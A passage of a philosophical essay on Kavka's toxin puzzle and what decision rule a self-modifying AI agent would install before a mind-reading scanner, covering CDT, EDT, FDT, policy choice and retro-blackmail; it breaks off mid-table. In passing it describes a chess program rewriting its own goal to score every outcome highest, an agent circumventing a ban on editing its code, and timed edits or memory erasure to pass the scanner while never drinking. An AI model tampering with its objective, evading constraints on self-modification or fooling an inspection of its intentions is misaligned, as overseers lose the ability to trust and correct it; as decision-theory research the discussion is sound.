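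This objection seems decisive against the view that any beneficial disposition makes the resulting acts rational. It has less force against the account in Gauthier's 1994 article, which Parfit does not discuss, because that account concerns ways of deliberating, and someone who burns manuscripts to preserve them is hardly deliberating.

Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". This fits the toxin offer, where the intention earns the million and the agent would rather not drink. Gauthier can reply that the agent can't choose the intention without also choosing to drink. Parfit can accept this and still call the drinking irrational, because a side effect can be unwelcome even when it is unavoidable.

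Parfit and Gauthier agree that the agent should become someone who would drink, if it can, but they disagree about what this involves. Gauthier thinks the agent only has to correct a mistake about its reasons, which it might do by thinking. Parfit thinks the agent has to get itself into a state that it considers defective, and that it may need something like a drug or a hypnotist to do so.

### Three changes the agent could make

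The contract forbids hypnosis and forgetting. If the billionaire dropped those clauses, the agent could come to value keeping its word, come to believe falsely that it has to drink to get the money, or change its view of what counts as a reason.

Suppose the agent promises itself that it will drink, and comes to value keeping its word at $15,000. By its new values, drinking is $5,000 better than refusing. This produces an intention in Kavka's sense, because drinking would keep a promise, which the agent now values. The agent doesn't need to believe anything false or forget where its new value came from. People who know that they love music only because their parents made them practise don't usually stop loving it.

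A taste for keeping promises is hard to acquire in time. The million is a reason to want the taste, but it doesn't make keeping promises more attractive in itself, so the agent can't acquire the taste just by seeing that having it would earn the money. Parfit mentions slower methods, such as developing habits, changing one's work and reading certain books, but these take longer than the one evening the agent has.

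The taste would also last beyond the afternoon. The agent would be willing to give up as much as $15,000 to keep a promise that no longer served any purpose. If each such promise cost it $3,000, 330 of them would use up the $990,000 gain. Other people might trust it more, which would offset some of the loss. But the agent has to do this calculation before it changes, because afterwards it will no longer consider keeping a pointless promise a waste.

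**A false belief that drinking is required.** The agent could come to believe that, under a hidden clause in the contract, the billionaire takes back the money from anyone who doesn't drink. This belief would also produce an intention in Kavka's sense, even though it is false, because in his 1978 paper Kavka requires a rational intention to have the right connection to "the agent's view of reasons", which can be mistaken.

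The agent would have to forget how it got the belief. Parfit describes a fatally ill person who pays a hypnotist to make them believe they are healthy. They could not keep this belief if they remembered paying for it. The toxin agent would also have to forget what its daughter told it about the contract, and avoid asking her again.

If the belief is only about this contract, it does the agent little harm beyond the day of illness. A broader belief, such as the belief that later sacrifices can secure earlier payments, could lead the agent to make pointless sacrifices for years.

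But the belief doesn't need to last until the afternoon. Suppose the hypnotist makes it wear off at 10 a.m. The agent sincerely intends to drink at midnight, remembers the truth in the morning and keeps the full $1,000,000 without drinking. The agent can arrange this in the evening because at midnight it won't know about the arrangement. A temporary taste for keeping promises would work as well if the agent forgot that it was temporary. If the agent remembered, it would foresee at midnight that it wouldn't drink.

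The agent could change its view of what counts as a reason and accept Gauthier's. This would affect all its later commitments, but it would perhaps do less harm than acquiring a taste for keeping promises. An agent that accepts Gauthier's view can drop commitments it should never have made, while one that loves keeping its word may keep those too.

It is harder to say how an agent could adopt this view in time. Parfit points out that the usefulness of a belief about rationality is not evidence that the belief is true. If the agent can't intend to drink without believing that drinking is rational, it may find the belief as hard to acquire as the intention. The belief would also have to last until the afternoon, which MacIntosh's reversion problem makes doubtful.

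Remembering how the agent came to hold Gauthier's view might undermine it less than the same kind of memory would undermine the false belief about the contract. Gauthier holds that ways of deliberating are rational because they are useful, so an agent that accepted his view could remember adopting it for its usefulness without seeing this as a reason to doubt it. Parfit would say this confuses practical reasons for having a belief with evidence for it. But the agent only has to find the view convincing until it has drunk the toxin.

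Whether the result would be an intention in Kavka's sense depends on which of his definitions one uses. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka requires the agent to value something about the act or its consequences. An agent that came to value following its best available plan would meet this requirement, though it would have changed its values as well as its view of reasons. An agent that saw the plan as a reason to drink but valued nothing about drinking would meet only the broader condition in the 1978 paper.

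## Rewriting the decision rule before midnight

A computer program with access to its own code could change how it chooses in one evening, by replacing the code that selects its acts. A drug, a hypnotist or years of re-education would be clumsier. The billionaire would probably treat such an edit as one of the gimmicks that the contract forbids, so this section assumes that the contract permits it. The agent then has until midnight to decide whether to rewrite its decision rule, and how.

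### Reflective inconsistency

Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent if an agent that uses it wishes for a different one. The agent judges the rules by its present one, so it doesn't need to accept another theory first. It also doesn't need to be able to edit itself. Someone who expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and regrets not being the sort of person who takes one, is reflectively inconsistent.

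Every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its later self had a rule that led to a different choice. The reverse isn't true, as Yudkowsky shows with a story about a superintelligence that can monitor thoughts. It offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save the child would fail the test, because the parent would still be choosing by consequences. A human parent might be unable to stop doing that, but a program could add an exception to its rule, covering labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. that day. The program wants a different rule even though its preferences never reverse.

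A causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem is in a similar position. Yudkowsky has it compare leaving its decision rule alone with adding an exception that makes it take only the closed box. If it adds the exception before the predictor examines it, the edit causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box, and the agent gets that instead of $1,000. Preferring any other rule to its own is enough to make the agent reflectively inconsistent. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that it would make this exact edit, since it might prefer some third rule even more.

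An agent could avoid this by valuing its way of thinking for its own sake. Yudkowsky imagines an agent so proud of its rationality that no bribe could make it change, and calls its consistency trivial. An agent facing the toxin offer would have to value its present rule at more than $990,000 to keep it.

### What the edit is worth

In the toxin version of Yudkowsky's argument, an agent that keeps its rule foresees that it will refuse the toxin, so it can't form the intention to drink and gets $0. If it edits itself to ensure that it will drink, and the scanner detects an intention in the edited agent, it gets $1,000,000 and a day of illness, for a net value of $990,000.

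The agent may be unsure whether a given edit will produce what the billionaire is paying for. Let s be the probability that the scanner finds an intention, d the probability that the edited agent drinks, and c the cost of making the edit. Then

U(edit) = $1,000,000s − $10,000d − c

A free edit that makes drinking certain is worth making if s, the agent's estimate of its chance of passing the scan, is above 1%. At 50%, the agent can expect to gain $490,000.

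This calculation uses the agent's present values, by which illness is bad, and it predicts what the edited agent will do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show why both features matter. In their model, each act has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy that will select its next act. (In a second version, the agent chooses its future values instead.) They compare three kinds of agent:

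- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever values it will have then. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug and changes its own goal, so that every outcome gets the highest score. It no longer needs to win at chess.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present values but assumes that its present policy will stay in charge, whatever edits it makes.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present values and correctly predicts how its edited self will behave.

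Everitt and colleagues don't discuss the toxin puzzle, but their three agents would treat the offer differently. The hedonistic agent could ignore the billionaire and make itself perfectly satisfied with $0. An ignorant agent that understood the scanner would value the edit at the full $1,000,000, because it would expect to refuse the toxin under its old policy. It would then drink the toxin the next day, which it had not predicted. Only the realistic agent would foresee drinking the toxin and value the edit at $990,000.

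An agent that follows CDT can approve the edit without taking a side on Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to do once the predictor has acted, but as Yudkowsky notes, all decision theories agree that it is rational to commit to one box beforehand, if one can. The edit to the toxin agent's rule likewise comes before the scan. It causes the agent to expect to drink, so the agent can form the intention that the scanner detects.

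Whether CDT endorses rewriting oneself depends on the timing. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a CDT agent that is about to face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would edit itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the edit and each would get 2. If they can edit themselves only after the copying, neither does, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. More generally, according to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), CDT recommends that an agent stop using CDT in future problems of this kind but keep using it in any that have already begun.

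The toxin agent has a reason to rewrite its decision rule only if it can do so before the midnight scan. If it gains access to its own code at one in the morning, it can no longer affect the scan, so it has no reason to make itself drink.

### Why an evidential agent would edit itself too

An evidential agent also refuses the toxin, even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. By 10 a.m. it knows its bank balance, so drinking can't give it any further evidence about the money. At midnight it can foresee this refusal as easily as a CDT agent can, so it has no less need of an edit.

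If the agent edits itself earlier in the evening, it will almost certainly win the million and be ill for a day, and if it doesn't, it will win nothing. The values are again $990,000 and $0. The edit is good news because it causes the payment, so the two theories agree.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, find the same agreement in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Because the agent can already see the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. An agent that follows either theory has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, for an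 expected payoff of $11,000. If it could bind itself beforehand to take only the second box whenever that box is full, its expected payoff would be $990,010, so either type of agent would accept the chance to do so. In the toxin offer, the agent can likewise see the money in its bank balance before it chooses whether to drink.

EDT and CDT could still disagree about an edit made between midnight and 10 a.m., though no source discusses this case. Suppose an EDT agent can't remember whether it had the intention at midnight, and believes that agents that edit themselves at 1 a.m. usually did have it. Editing itself then would be evidence that it will get the money, so EDT could recommend the edit. CDT would not, because the scan is already over. An agent that remembers its state at midnight and trusts the scanner has no such uncertainty, so under either theory it would have to make the edit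 before midnight.

### A single instruction to drink

The $990,000 calculation assumes an edit that ensures the agent drinks, and such an edit is harder to write than it looks. Most of the literature on self-modification is about other problems, so the three attempts below apply its arguments to Kavka's offer.

The smallest change the agent could make is to keep its decision rule and add one line instructing it to drink the toxin at two o'clock tomorrow. This resembles the exceptions that Yudkowsky's agents write for themselves. The agent would be ill for a day but would behave as before on every other occasion.

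But the agent can still edit itself the next morning, and it would choose that edit by its old rule. At 10 a.m., with the million in its account, keeping the line costs $10,000 and deleting it costs nothing, so it deletes the line. It would do the same if the account were empty. At midnight, the agent can foresee this deletion, so it doesn't expect to drink, doesn't intend to, and gets $0. This is MacIntosh's reversion problem again, except that the agent reverts by editing itself rather than by changing its mind.

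A theorem by Everitt and colleagues helps explain why the edit looks attractive in the evening and pointless in the morning. They prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will switch only to policies that do just as well by its original values. The proof assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its edits to itself. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) keeps it when studying agents that are not perfectly rational.

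Kavka's scanner violates the assumption that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's code. The billionaire pays for a fact about the agent's mind, so an edit that makes the agent drink can be worth $990,000. After the scan, the assumption holds again because neither the bank nor the toxin responds to the agent's code. A realistic agent choosing its policy at 10 a.m. would therefore reject any policy that includes drinking.

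The same thing would happen to a Gödel machine, a design by Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues use as an example. It may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will improve its expected outcome. In the morning it could easily prove that deleting the line would save $10,000. If it could foresee that proof the evening before, it couldn't prove that adding the line would earn anything.

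One remedy is for the added line to also block changes to itself until the agent has drunk the toxin. A forum post, *Algorithm dependent problems with self modification*, explains why edits that govern later edits are a special case. An agent can become a vegetarian and then come to enjoy skydiving without either change affecting the other, but a change to the system that makes changes affects everything after it.

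A ban on deleting the line wouldn't be enough either. The rest of the agent would still follow CDT and would be willing to spend up to $10,000 to get around the ban. It could pour the toxin down the sink, pay an engineer to remove the line, or switch itself off until the evening. Whoever wrote the edit would have to anticipate every such workaround before midnight, and the agent looking for one the next day would be just as clever.

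### An edit that expires after midnight

Perhaps the agent could make itself willing to drink, but only for a few minutes. The new code would take effect at 11:55 p.m. and restore the old rule at 12:05 a.m. If the agent passed the scan, it would keep the full $1,000,000 and never drink.

Whether this could work depends on how much of the program the scanner reads. A crude scanner might read only the part that is active at midnight and find a rule that favours drinking. A scanner that read the whole program would also find the line restoring the old rule, and could predict that the program will refuse the toxin in the afternoon. It would correctly report no intention, because a timer in the code amounts to planning to intend tonight and change one's mind in the morning, which Kavka ruled out.

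The parent in Yudkowsky's example could use a temporary edit because the superintelligence watches during the same hour that the parent chooses a box. In the toxin offer, the scan and the drinking are at least twelve hours apart. If the edit covered only the scan, the agent would decide that afternoon under its old rule whether to drink, and drinking is what the intention is about. The agent could safely let the edit expire at three o'clock, once it has drunk the toxin.

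The hypnotist's temporary belief did better than this because the agent at midnight didn't know that the belief would wear off. A program could do the same by asking a friend to restore yesterday's version of its code at 10 a.m., and then erasing its memory of the request. At midnight, nothing in the program would refer to an expiry. The agent would sincerely intend to drink and would win the money, but only through the kind of forgetting that the original contract forbids.

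### A general rule for keeping plans

The third edit replaces the agent's decision rule with something like Gauthier's way of deliberating. Under the new rule, the agent carries out any plan that was worth adopting, as long as doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Gauthier's agent has to be persuaded to deliberate this way, but an agent that can rewrite itself can install the rule.

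The difference matters in the morning, when Gauthier's agent is vulnerable to MacIntosh's reversion problem. The edited agent isn't, because it would decide whether to edit itself in the same way as it decides everything else. The plan to intend to drink and then drink was worth adopting, and carrying it out leaves the agent $990,000 better off than if it had never made the plan. Deleting the rule would prevent it from drinking, so it keeps the rule. It also doesn't want to pour the toxin away or hire an engineer, so nobody has to list forbidden tricks.

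Soares and Fallenstein's account of CDT suggests that a causal agent would want a permanent edit of this sort. A CDT agent's preferences stay the same, but at each moment it evaluates its options only by their effects from then on, so what it is trying to achieve changes over time. The agent can foresee this change and would give something up to prevent it, so it would install a rule that holds "forevermore".

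Under the new rule, the agent drinks if it finds the million in its account and doesn't drink otherwise, so the billionaire's decision would look correct afterwards whether or not the billionaire paid. MacDermott and colleagues avoid a related circularity in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, and so on what the agent would do if it saw a full box. The billionaire could similarly check what the program would do if it found the money, which is to drink.

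The results below assume a perfect scanner that reads the whole program, and an agent that remembers what it has done:

| Edit made in the evening | What the agent would do the next day | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Refuse | $0 |
| **One instruction to drink** | Delete the instruction and refuse | $0 |
| **One instruction that it can't delete or evade** | Drink | $990,000, if this counts as an intention |
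| **A new rule that expires after the scan** | Return to the old rule and refuse | $0 |
| **A general rule that also governs edits** | Drink | $990,000 |

### Is a bare instruction an intention?

The third row has a condition because the billionaire is paying for an intention to drink, not a guarantee that the agent will. An instruction that the agent can't delete is very like the commands to oneself that Kavka distinguished from intentions, except that it settles what will happen. On his account an intention rests on reasons for acting, and the agent has no reason to drink, although it had an excellent reason to install the instruction.

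*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an operational definition of intention for artificial agents that leads to a similar result. In its simplest form, an agent intends an outcome of its act if another act would be just as good for it, were that act guaranteed to cause the outcome too. A robot surgeon whose patient dies during the operation intended to save the patient and did not intend the death. By this test, the toxin agent intends to win the million when it edits itself, since leaving its code alone would have been just as good if that had also won the money. But it does not drink for the sake of any outcome, because refusing is already better by its own values. An agent with the general rule would at least be drinking in order to complete a plan.

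Rudy-Hiller requires less than Kavka does, only a motive that could explain the act, but a bare instruction may fail even this test. Rudy-Hiller argues that if the only thing that explains what someone will do is a mechanism that bypasses their agency, they can predict that they will do it but can't intend to. An agent that asked itself why it was drinking the toxin could answer only that the instruction was in its code. Mele makes a related point about ordinary intentions. If someone asks him why he switched on his computer and he replies that he intended to, he has said that it wasn't an accident but hasn't given his reason.

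A defender of the bare instruction could reply that it does much of what intentions do. It controls conduct, it stays in place without reconsideration, and the agent can plan its week around being ill. Mele's condition for intending is also fairly easy to meet, since it rules out only agents that are convinced they won't even try. But meeting that condition isn't enough to make something an intention. A sleepwalker who knows their habits may not be convinced that they will stay in bed tonight, yet they don't therefore intend to sleepwalk.

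A mechanism that bypasses an agent's reasons can still help it form a real intention. Rudy-Hiller's example is Myrna, an academic who keeps checking her email and so can't reliably intend to meet her deadlines. She installs a program that blocks her email for several hours and that she can't remove. She can then form the intention and keep it, knowing exactly how the blocker works. However, Myrna has good reasons to meet her deadlines, while the toxin agent has no reason to drink the toxin.

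Laura, another of Rudy-Hiller's characters, is a closer match. She has Tourette syndrome, and during a philosophy talk she feels that she will start cursing within a minute, whatever she does. She decides to curse at once, perhaps to gain a sense of control, and does so intentionally. People can therefore intend something they regard as inevitable, provided they think it is up to them whether they do it intentionally.

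The single instruction could therefore serve the same purpose as the machine that administers the toxin at three o'clock if the agent hasn't already drunk it. If the agent couldn't remove or evade the instruction, it could decide at midnight to drink deliberately at two, as Mele's Ted would. It may also need Ted's trait of never dropping an intention without a reason. The instruction would remove the $10,000 reason for giving up the intention, though it wouldn't itself be the intention.

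An agent that is unsure how the scanner classifies these cases has to account for that doubt when choosing an edit. Suppose it thinks that a bare instruction it can't delete has a 60% chance of counting as an intention, and that the general rule has a 95% chance. The instruction is worth $590,000, because the agent will drink even if it fails the scan. The general rule is worth $940,500, because under that rule the agent drinks only if it finds the money. The general rule is better by $350,500 on this offer alone, so the agent should install it unless it expects to lose more than that by keeping other plans later.

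## What successor rule a causal decision theorist would write

A general rule for keeping plans would win the toxin offer, but an agent that follows CDT would write a narrower one. It chooses its successor rule, the one that will replace its present rule, by what the choice will cause. A rewrite at 9 p.m. can affect a scan at midnight but not one that took place at 6 p.m., so the agent has no reason to make its successor put up with an illness for the sake of the earlier scan.

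According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t would make its successor act in whatever way would have been best to choose at t, judged by what the agent could still affect at t. So in Newcomb-like problems, where other people or programs act on information about how the agent decides, the successor still chooses like an ordinary CDT agent if the problem began before t.

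The successor therefore doesn't honour commitments just because they are commitments. Suppose the agent somehow resolved this morning to swim in a freezing lake at 10 p.m., a friend paid it for the resolution at noon, and nobody will ever know whether it swims. Under a rule written at 9 p.m., the successor would skip the swim, because swimming can't bring in any more money. Under the same rule, it would swim if the friend were instead going to check for the resolution at 9.30 p.m. and pay then.

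### Two billionaires and one rewrite

Suppose the agent gets access to its own code at 9 p.m. and has two offers. The first is Kavka's, with a scan at midnight and a toxin to drink at two o'clock tomorrow. The second comes from another billionaire, who copied the agent's program at 6 p.m. and used the copy to forecast whether the agent would drink a second toxin at four o'clock tomorrow. If the forecast was yes, this billionaire put $1,000,000 into a sealed account that the agent can't inspect until the day after. The forecast is accurate and allows for any rewriting the agent does at 9 p.m. Each toxin causes an illness as bad as losing $10,000.

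Let r be the agent's probability that the sealed account contains the million. The agent can install a rule that drinks neither toxin, only the first, or both:

| Rule installed at 9 p.m. | Value by CDT's calculation | What agents with this rule receive |
|---|---|---|
| **Drink neither** | $1,000,000r | $0 |
| **Drink only the first** | $1,000,000r + $990,000 | $990,000 |
| **Drink both** | $1,000,000r + $980,000 | $1,980,000 |

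A CDT agent uses the same r in every row, because the second billionaire filled the account or left it empty before 9 p.m. By its calculation, drinking only the first toxin therefore earns $10,000 more than drinking both, whatever r is. The agent installs that rule, but the forecaster predicted this, so the second account is empty and the agent receives $990,000. It would pay up to $10,000 to stop someone from giving it the rule of drinking both, which earns $1,980,000.

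Once the agent knows which rule it will choose, it can correctly infer that the sealed account is empty and expect exactly $990,000. It disagrees with its critics about what would have happened if it had chosen the other rule. By its own calculation, the account would still have been empty, and the only effect of the second toxin would have been an illness.

Agents with the third rule end up with more money, but that doesn't give a CDT agent who wants money a reason to install the rule at 9 p.m. Those agents are richer because they had a full account before they did any rewriting, and at 9 p.m. a CDT agent doesn't regard the contents of the account as something it can choose. If the second billionaire offered to make a fresh forecast from whatever program was running at 10 p.m., the agent would install the third rule. Building a separate program at 9 p.m. and handing over control to it wouldn't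 help either, because that has no more effect on the 6 p.m. forecast than editing the existing program does.

With access to its code at 5 p.m., the same agent would have installed the third rule, because the second billionaire would then have copied a program that drinks both toxins. Waiting four hours costs it $990,000. A CDT agent that expects such offers but doesn't know when they will come has a reason to rewrite itself as early as it can.

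An EDT agent would do better here. It can't check the sealed account, so drinking the second toxin would give it strong evidence that the money is there. It would therefore drink that toxin even without a rewrite, and at 9 p.m. it would install the third rule for the same reason.

### Does the forecast cover the rewrite?

The $1,980,000 depends on a forecaster who can foresee how the agent will change itself at 9 p.m. Suppose the second billionaire can work out how any rule would behave but can't tell which rule an undecided agent will pick, and so guesses whether to fill the account. The agent's choice of rule then has no connection with the money, causal or otherwise, so even an agent that cares about non-causal connections has no reason to install a rule that requires drinking the second toxin.

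This situation is more realistic than it may sound. It is fairly easy to predict what a convinced follower of CDT will do with two boxes, but much harder to predict whether someone torn between theories will end up convinced, since that may depend on temperament or on the last argument they heard. A waverer who took this into account might also write a successor that treats old forecasts differently from new ones, so a rule that depends on the agent's history is not limited to agents that start out with CDT.

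A very detailed forecast raises the opposite problem. If the second billionaire made the forecast by running the copied program through a simulated evening, the agent deliberating at 9 p.m. may wonder whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, choosing to drink both toxins will *cause* the billionaire to fill the account. Let s be its probability of being the simulation. By CDT's own calculation, installing the third rule instead of the second then gains

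$1,000,000s − $10,000(1 − s)

This is positive when s is above about 1%. The cut-off would disappear, but only if the agent, as a simulation, would care about the original's bank account. An agent that wanted money only for itself would gain nothing by enriching the original. The argument also doesn't apply if the billionaire made the forecast by studying the code without running it.

### Retro-blackmail

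A late cut-off makes the agent miss an opportunity in the two-billionaire case. Soares and Fallenstein show that it can also expose an agent to threats. In the basic version of their example, a researcher who can predict an artificial agent's actions from its source code has written a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

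Once the virus is released, a CDT agent pays, because paying loses it $100 million and refusing loses it $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. But if a CDT agent could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained its code, it would make itself refuse to pay, and the researcher would not release the virus.

In the retro-blackmail version, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself, but has not yet decided whether to release the virus. An agent that reliably rewrote itself to refuse would still be safe, because the researcher could predict this from the original code. A CDT agent doesn't make the change, because it treats the researcher's prediction as the output of a separate copy that it can't influence. If that copy gives in, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and an agent that has made itself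 refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent certain of this would pay $49 million to avoid the change, just under the $50 million it expects the change to cost.

Rewriting earlier doesn't help here, because the researcher reasons from the agent's original program, which predates every rewrite. It would have solved the problem of the second billionaire, who copied whatever program was running at 6 p.m. But even a CDT agent that thought about retro-blackmail on its first day would already regard the behaviour of any future copy of its original code as outside its control. People rarely have to worry about this, but old versions of a program often survive in archives.

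Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modifying systems that approximate CDT would not converge on a satisfactory decision procedure, so designers can't leave the problem for the system to fix. Their claim that the successor will have a cut-off follows from how CDT evaluates a rewrite. Their claim that the successor is unsatisfactory is more open to dispute, because a causal theorist can say that the agent did as well as it could against someone who had already formed a view of it. Two-boxers say the same about Newcomb's problem.

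### Choosing a policy before the observations

Several rules would drink the first toxin without any further rewriting, and some would drink both. One option is to choose a whole policy, a plan that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. The agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

U(π) = Σ P(S would hold if the agent followed π) × value(π and S)

This is CDT's sum with policies in place of acts. It uses the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything relevant, such as its bank balance. When the agent later observes something, it does what the chosen policy prescribes for that observation. Researchers call such rules "updateless" because the agent doesn't use the observation to re-evaluate its policy.

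In the toxin offer the observation is the balance at 10 a.m., and there are four policies. Suppose that the scanner checks whether the agent intends to drink if it finds the money, and that it is right nine times in ten:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| **Drink whatever the balance** | $890,000 |
| **Drink only if the money is there** | $891,000 |
| **Drink only if the money is missing** | $91,000 |
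| **Never drink** | $100,000 |

The best policy is to drink only if the money is there. It is worth $1,000 more than drinking regardless, because it spares the agent a pointless illness in the one case in ten where the scanner fails to detect the agent's intention. Gauthier's agent behaves the same way, and Soares and Fallenstein list his 1994 article as a forerunner of policy choice. They credit the fuller idea, updateless decision theory, to Wei Dai in 2009.

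They argue for it on the grounds that an agent choosing among policies has more options. It can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, while an agent that reconsiders after each observation can't always do what the best policy requires. The agent that chooses among policies therefore never does worse, judged by the probabilities it started with.

Policy choice also avoids a mistake that EDT agents make. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a company scandal. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in only two cases, when there is no scandal and the agent would pay, and when there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because it reasons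 that paying would mean there is no scandal.

A policy of paying does not prevent a scandal, and it costs $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without one. Its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with only $600,000 for a policy of refusing. The EDT agent's readiness to act on good news earned it an extra $990,000 from the second billionaire, but it is very expensive here.

The weakness of policy choice is that its result depends on the time from which the agent evaluates policies. If the agent evaluates them as things stood at 9 p.m., it holds the sealed account fixed and drinks only the first toxin, just as CDT's successor does. If it evaluates them as things stood at 5 p.m., before the copying, it drinks both. Policy choice therefore still has a cut-off, only at a different time, and Soares and Fallenstein accept that a causal version of the rule would still pay in the retro-blackmail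 case.

The agent also can't just evaluate policies from the earliest possible standpoint. It has to set aside what it knows about its bank balance to drink the toxin, but it presumably shouldn't set aside what it knows about toxins. Before it existed, it had no probabilities, so a standpoint that early would have to be invented, and it is unclear which policy would look best from there.

Soares and Fallenstein present policy choice as a variant of CDT. It still evaluates options causally, but it recommends drinking the toxin in the afternoon, whereas CDT recommends refusing. For the toxin offer, then, an agent that adopted policy choice would have changed its decision rule.

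### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* proposes a rule (FDT) that departs further from CDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a function, a fixed procedure for turning a description of a problem into an act. It chooses the output that would lead to the best results, counting everything that depends on the function, including predictions that other people have already made by working out its output.

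In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, or twin, a CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so it defects. An FDT agent reasons that both programs compute the same function, so they will make the same choice. It gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates.

The second billionaire's forecast works like the twin's choice. If the agent's function returns "drink", an accurate forecaster who worked through that function got the same answer and filled the account. An FDT agent therefore drinks the second toxin.

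Kavka's offer is less straightforward, because his billionaire pays for an intention and not for a forecast. But the agent can form the intention only if it expects to drink, so at midnight it has to predict whether it will. It does this by working out what it will do on finding the million, which is the same calculation it will make the next afternoon. If the answer were "refuse", it wouldn't form the intention or receive the money. So in the afternoon an FDT agent compares $990,000 for drinking with $0 for refusing, even though it can see the million in its account.

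This seems strange, because the agent knows it has the money and is reasoning about a case in which it doesn't. *Functional Decision Theory* discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which events happen in the same order. A driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that they will pay on reaching the city. An FDT agent pays when it gets there. A defender of this choice can say that no one rescued by an accurate driver refuses to pay, so keeping the money was never a real possibility.

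The defence is a little weaker for the toxin, because an agent that sincerely intends to drink and then changes its mind, to its own surprise, gets $1,000,000 and avoids the illness. However good the scanner is, this outcome is impossible only if the agent correctly predicts what it will do.

FDT also doesn't explain how to work out what would be true if a function returned something other than its actual output, an objection Schwarz raises in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If the function returns "drink", supposing that it returns "refuse" is like supposing that seven and five make thirteen, and it is hard to say what else would change. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory way of handling such suppositions. FDT's advice is clear when the other party runs an exact copy of the agent's program, but much less clear when the other party has only a rough idea of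 how the agent thinks.

FDT is a new theory, unlike the causal form of policy choice. A CDT agent rewriting itself at 9 p.m. would accept FDT's advice only about forecasts made after that time.

### Spohn's reflexive models

If Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, is right, the agent may not need a new rule at all. Spohn argues that CDT already recommends drinking the toxin, provided that the agent describes its situation fully. (The prize in Spohn's version is $10,000, but the argument works equally well with a million.)

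Descriptions of the toxin puzzle usually include whether the agent drinks, how it feels afterwards, what the scanner reads and whether the billionaire pays. The payment depends on the scanner's reading. Drinking affects how the agent feels but not the reading, so CDT recommends refusing.

This description leaves out the decision itself. Spohn adds the decision, by which he means the whole state of belief and desire that results in an intention, and calls the enlarged description "reflexive". The answer then depends on when the agent decides. If it decides in the afternoon, its decision affects only whether it drinks, and it should refuse. If it decides before midnight, its decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink then leads to $990,000 and deciding not to leads to $0, so CDT recommends deciding to drink.

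If we delete the decision from the second description, tomorrow's drinking and tonight's scanner reading remain connected. Spohn attributes this connection to their common cause, the deleted decision. He denies that anything acts backwards in time, even though the drinking now appears to affect the earlier scan.

Unlike EDT, Spohn's theory gives weight to such a connection only when the agent's own decision is the common cause. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Spohn's agent smokes if it wants to, since abstaining wouldn't remove the gene. Suppose instead that the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. Spohn thinks a rational agent then won't have the desire, and so won't smoke.

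The argument extends to Newcomb's problem if the agent was committed to taking one box before the prediction. Spohn, who had defended taking both boxes since 1976, suggests that a rational agent may have been committed to one box all along without thinking about it, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. Spohn admits this may be the weak part of the account, but sees no such weakness in the toxin case, where the billionaire explicitly asks for an early decision.

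That treatment still assumes much of what Kavka doubts. For Spohn, an agent that has decided refuses to reconsider and doesn't even think that it might. Kavka's agent has not yet decided in this sense, because it knows it will look at its bank balance tomorrow and choose whether to drink. Spohn points out that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning without deciding again. But most such plans still serve a purpose in the morning, and the toxin agent's plan would not.

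Spohn therefore shows that a CDT agent that can fix its choice before midnight should choose to drink. An agent that recalculates at every step can't fix its choice in advance, and would need a rewrite to become the kind of agent Spohn's model describes. Spohn leaves open what rule an agent should follow when it faces several decisions in a row, and thinks nobody knows. The toxin model avoids this difficulty because it contains only one decision.

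The rules give these results when both billionaires make their offers:

| Rule | What it requires | Is it a new theory? | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT's successor, written at 9 p.m.** | Access to the code by 9 p.m. | It is the rule CDT itself selects | $990,000 |
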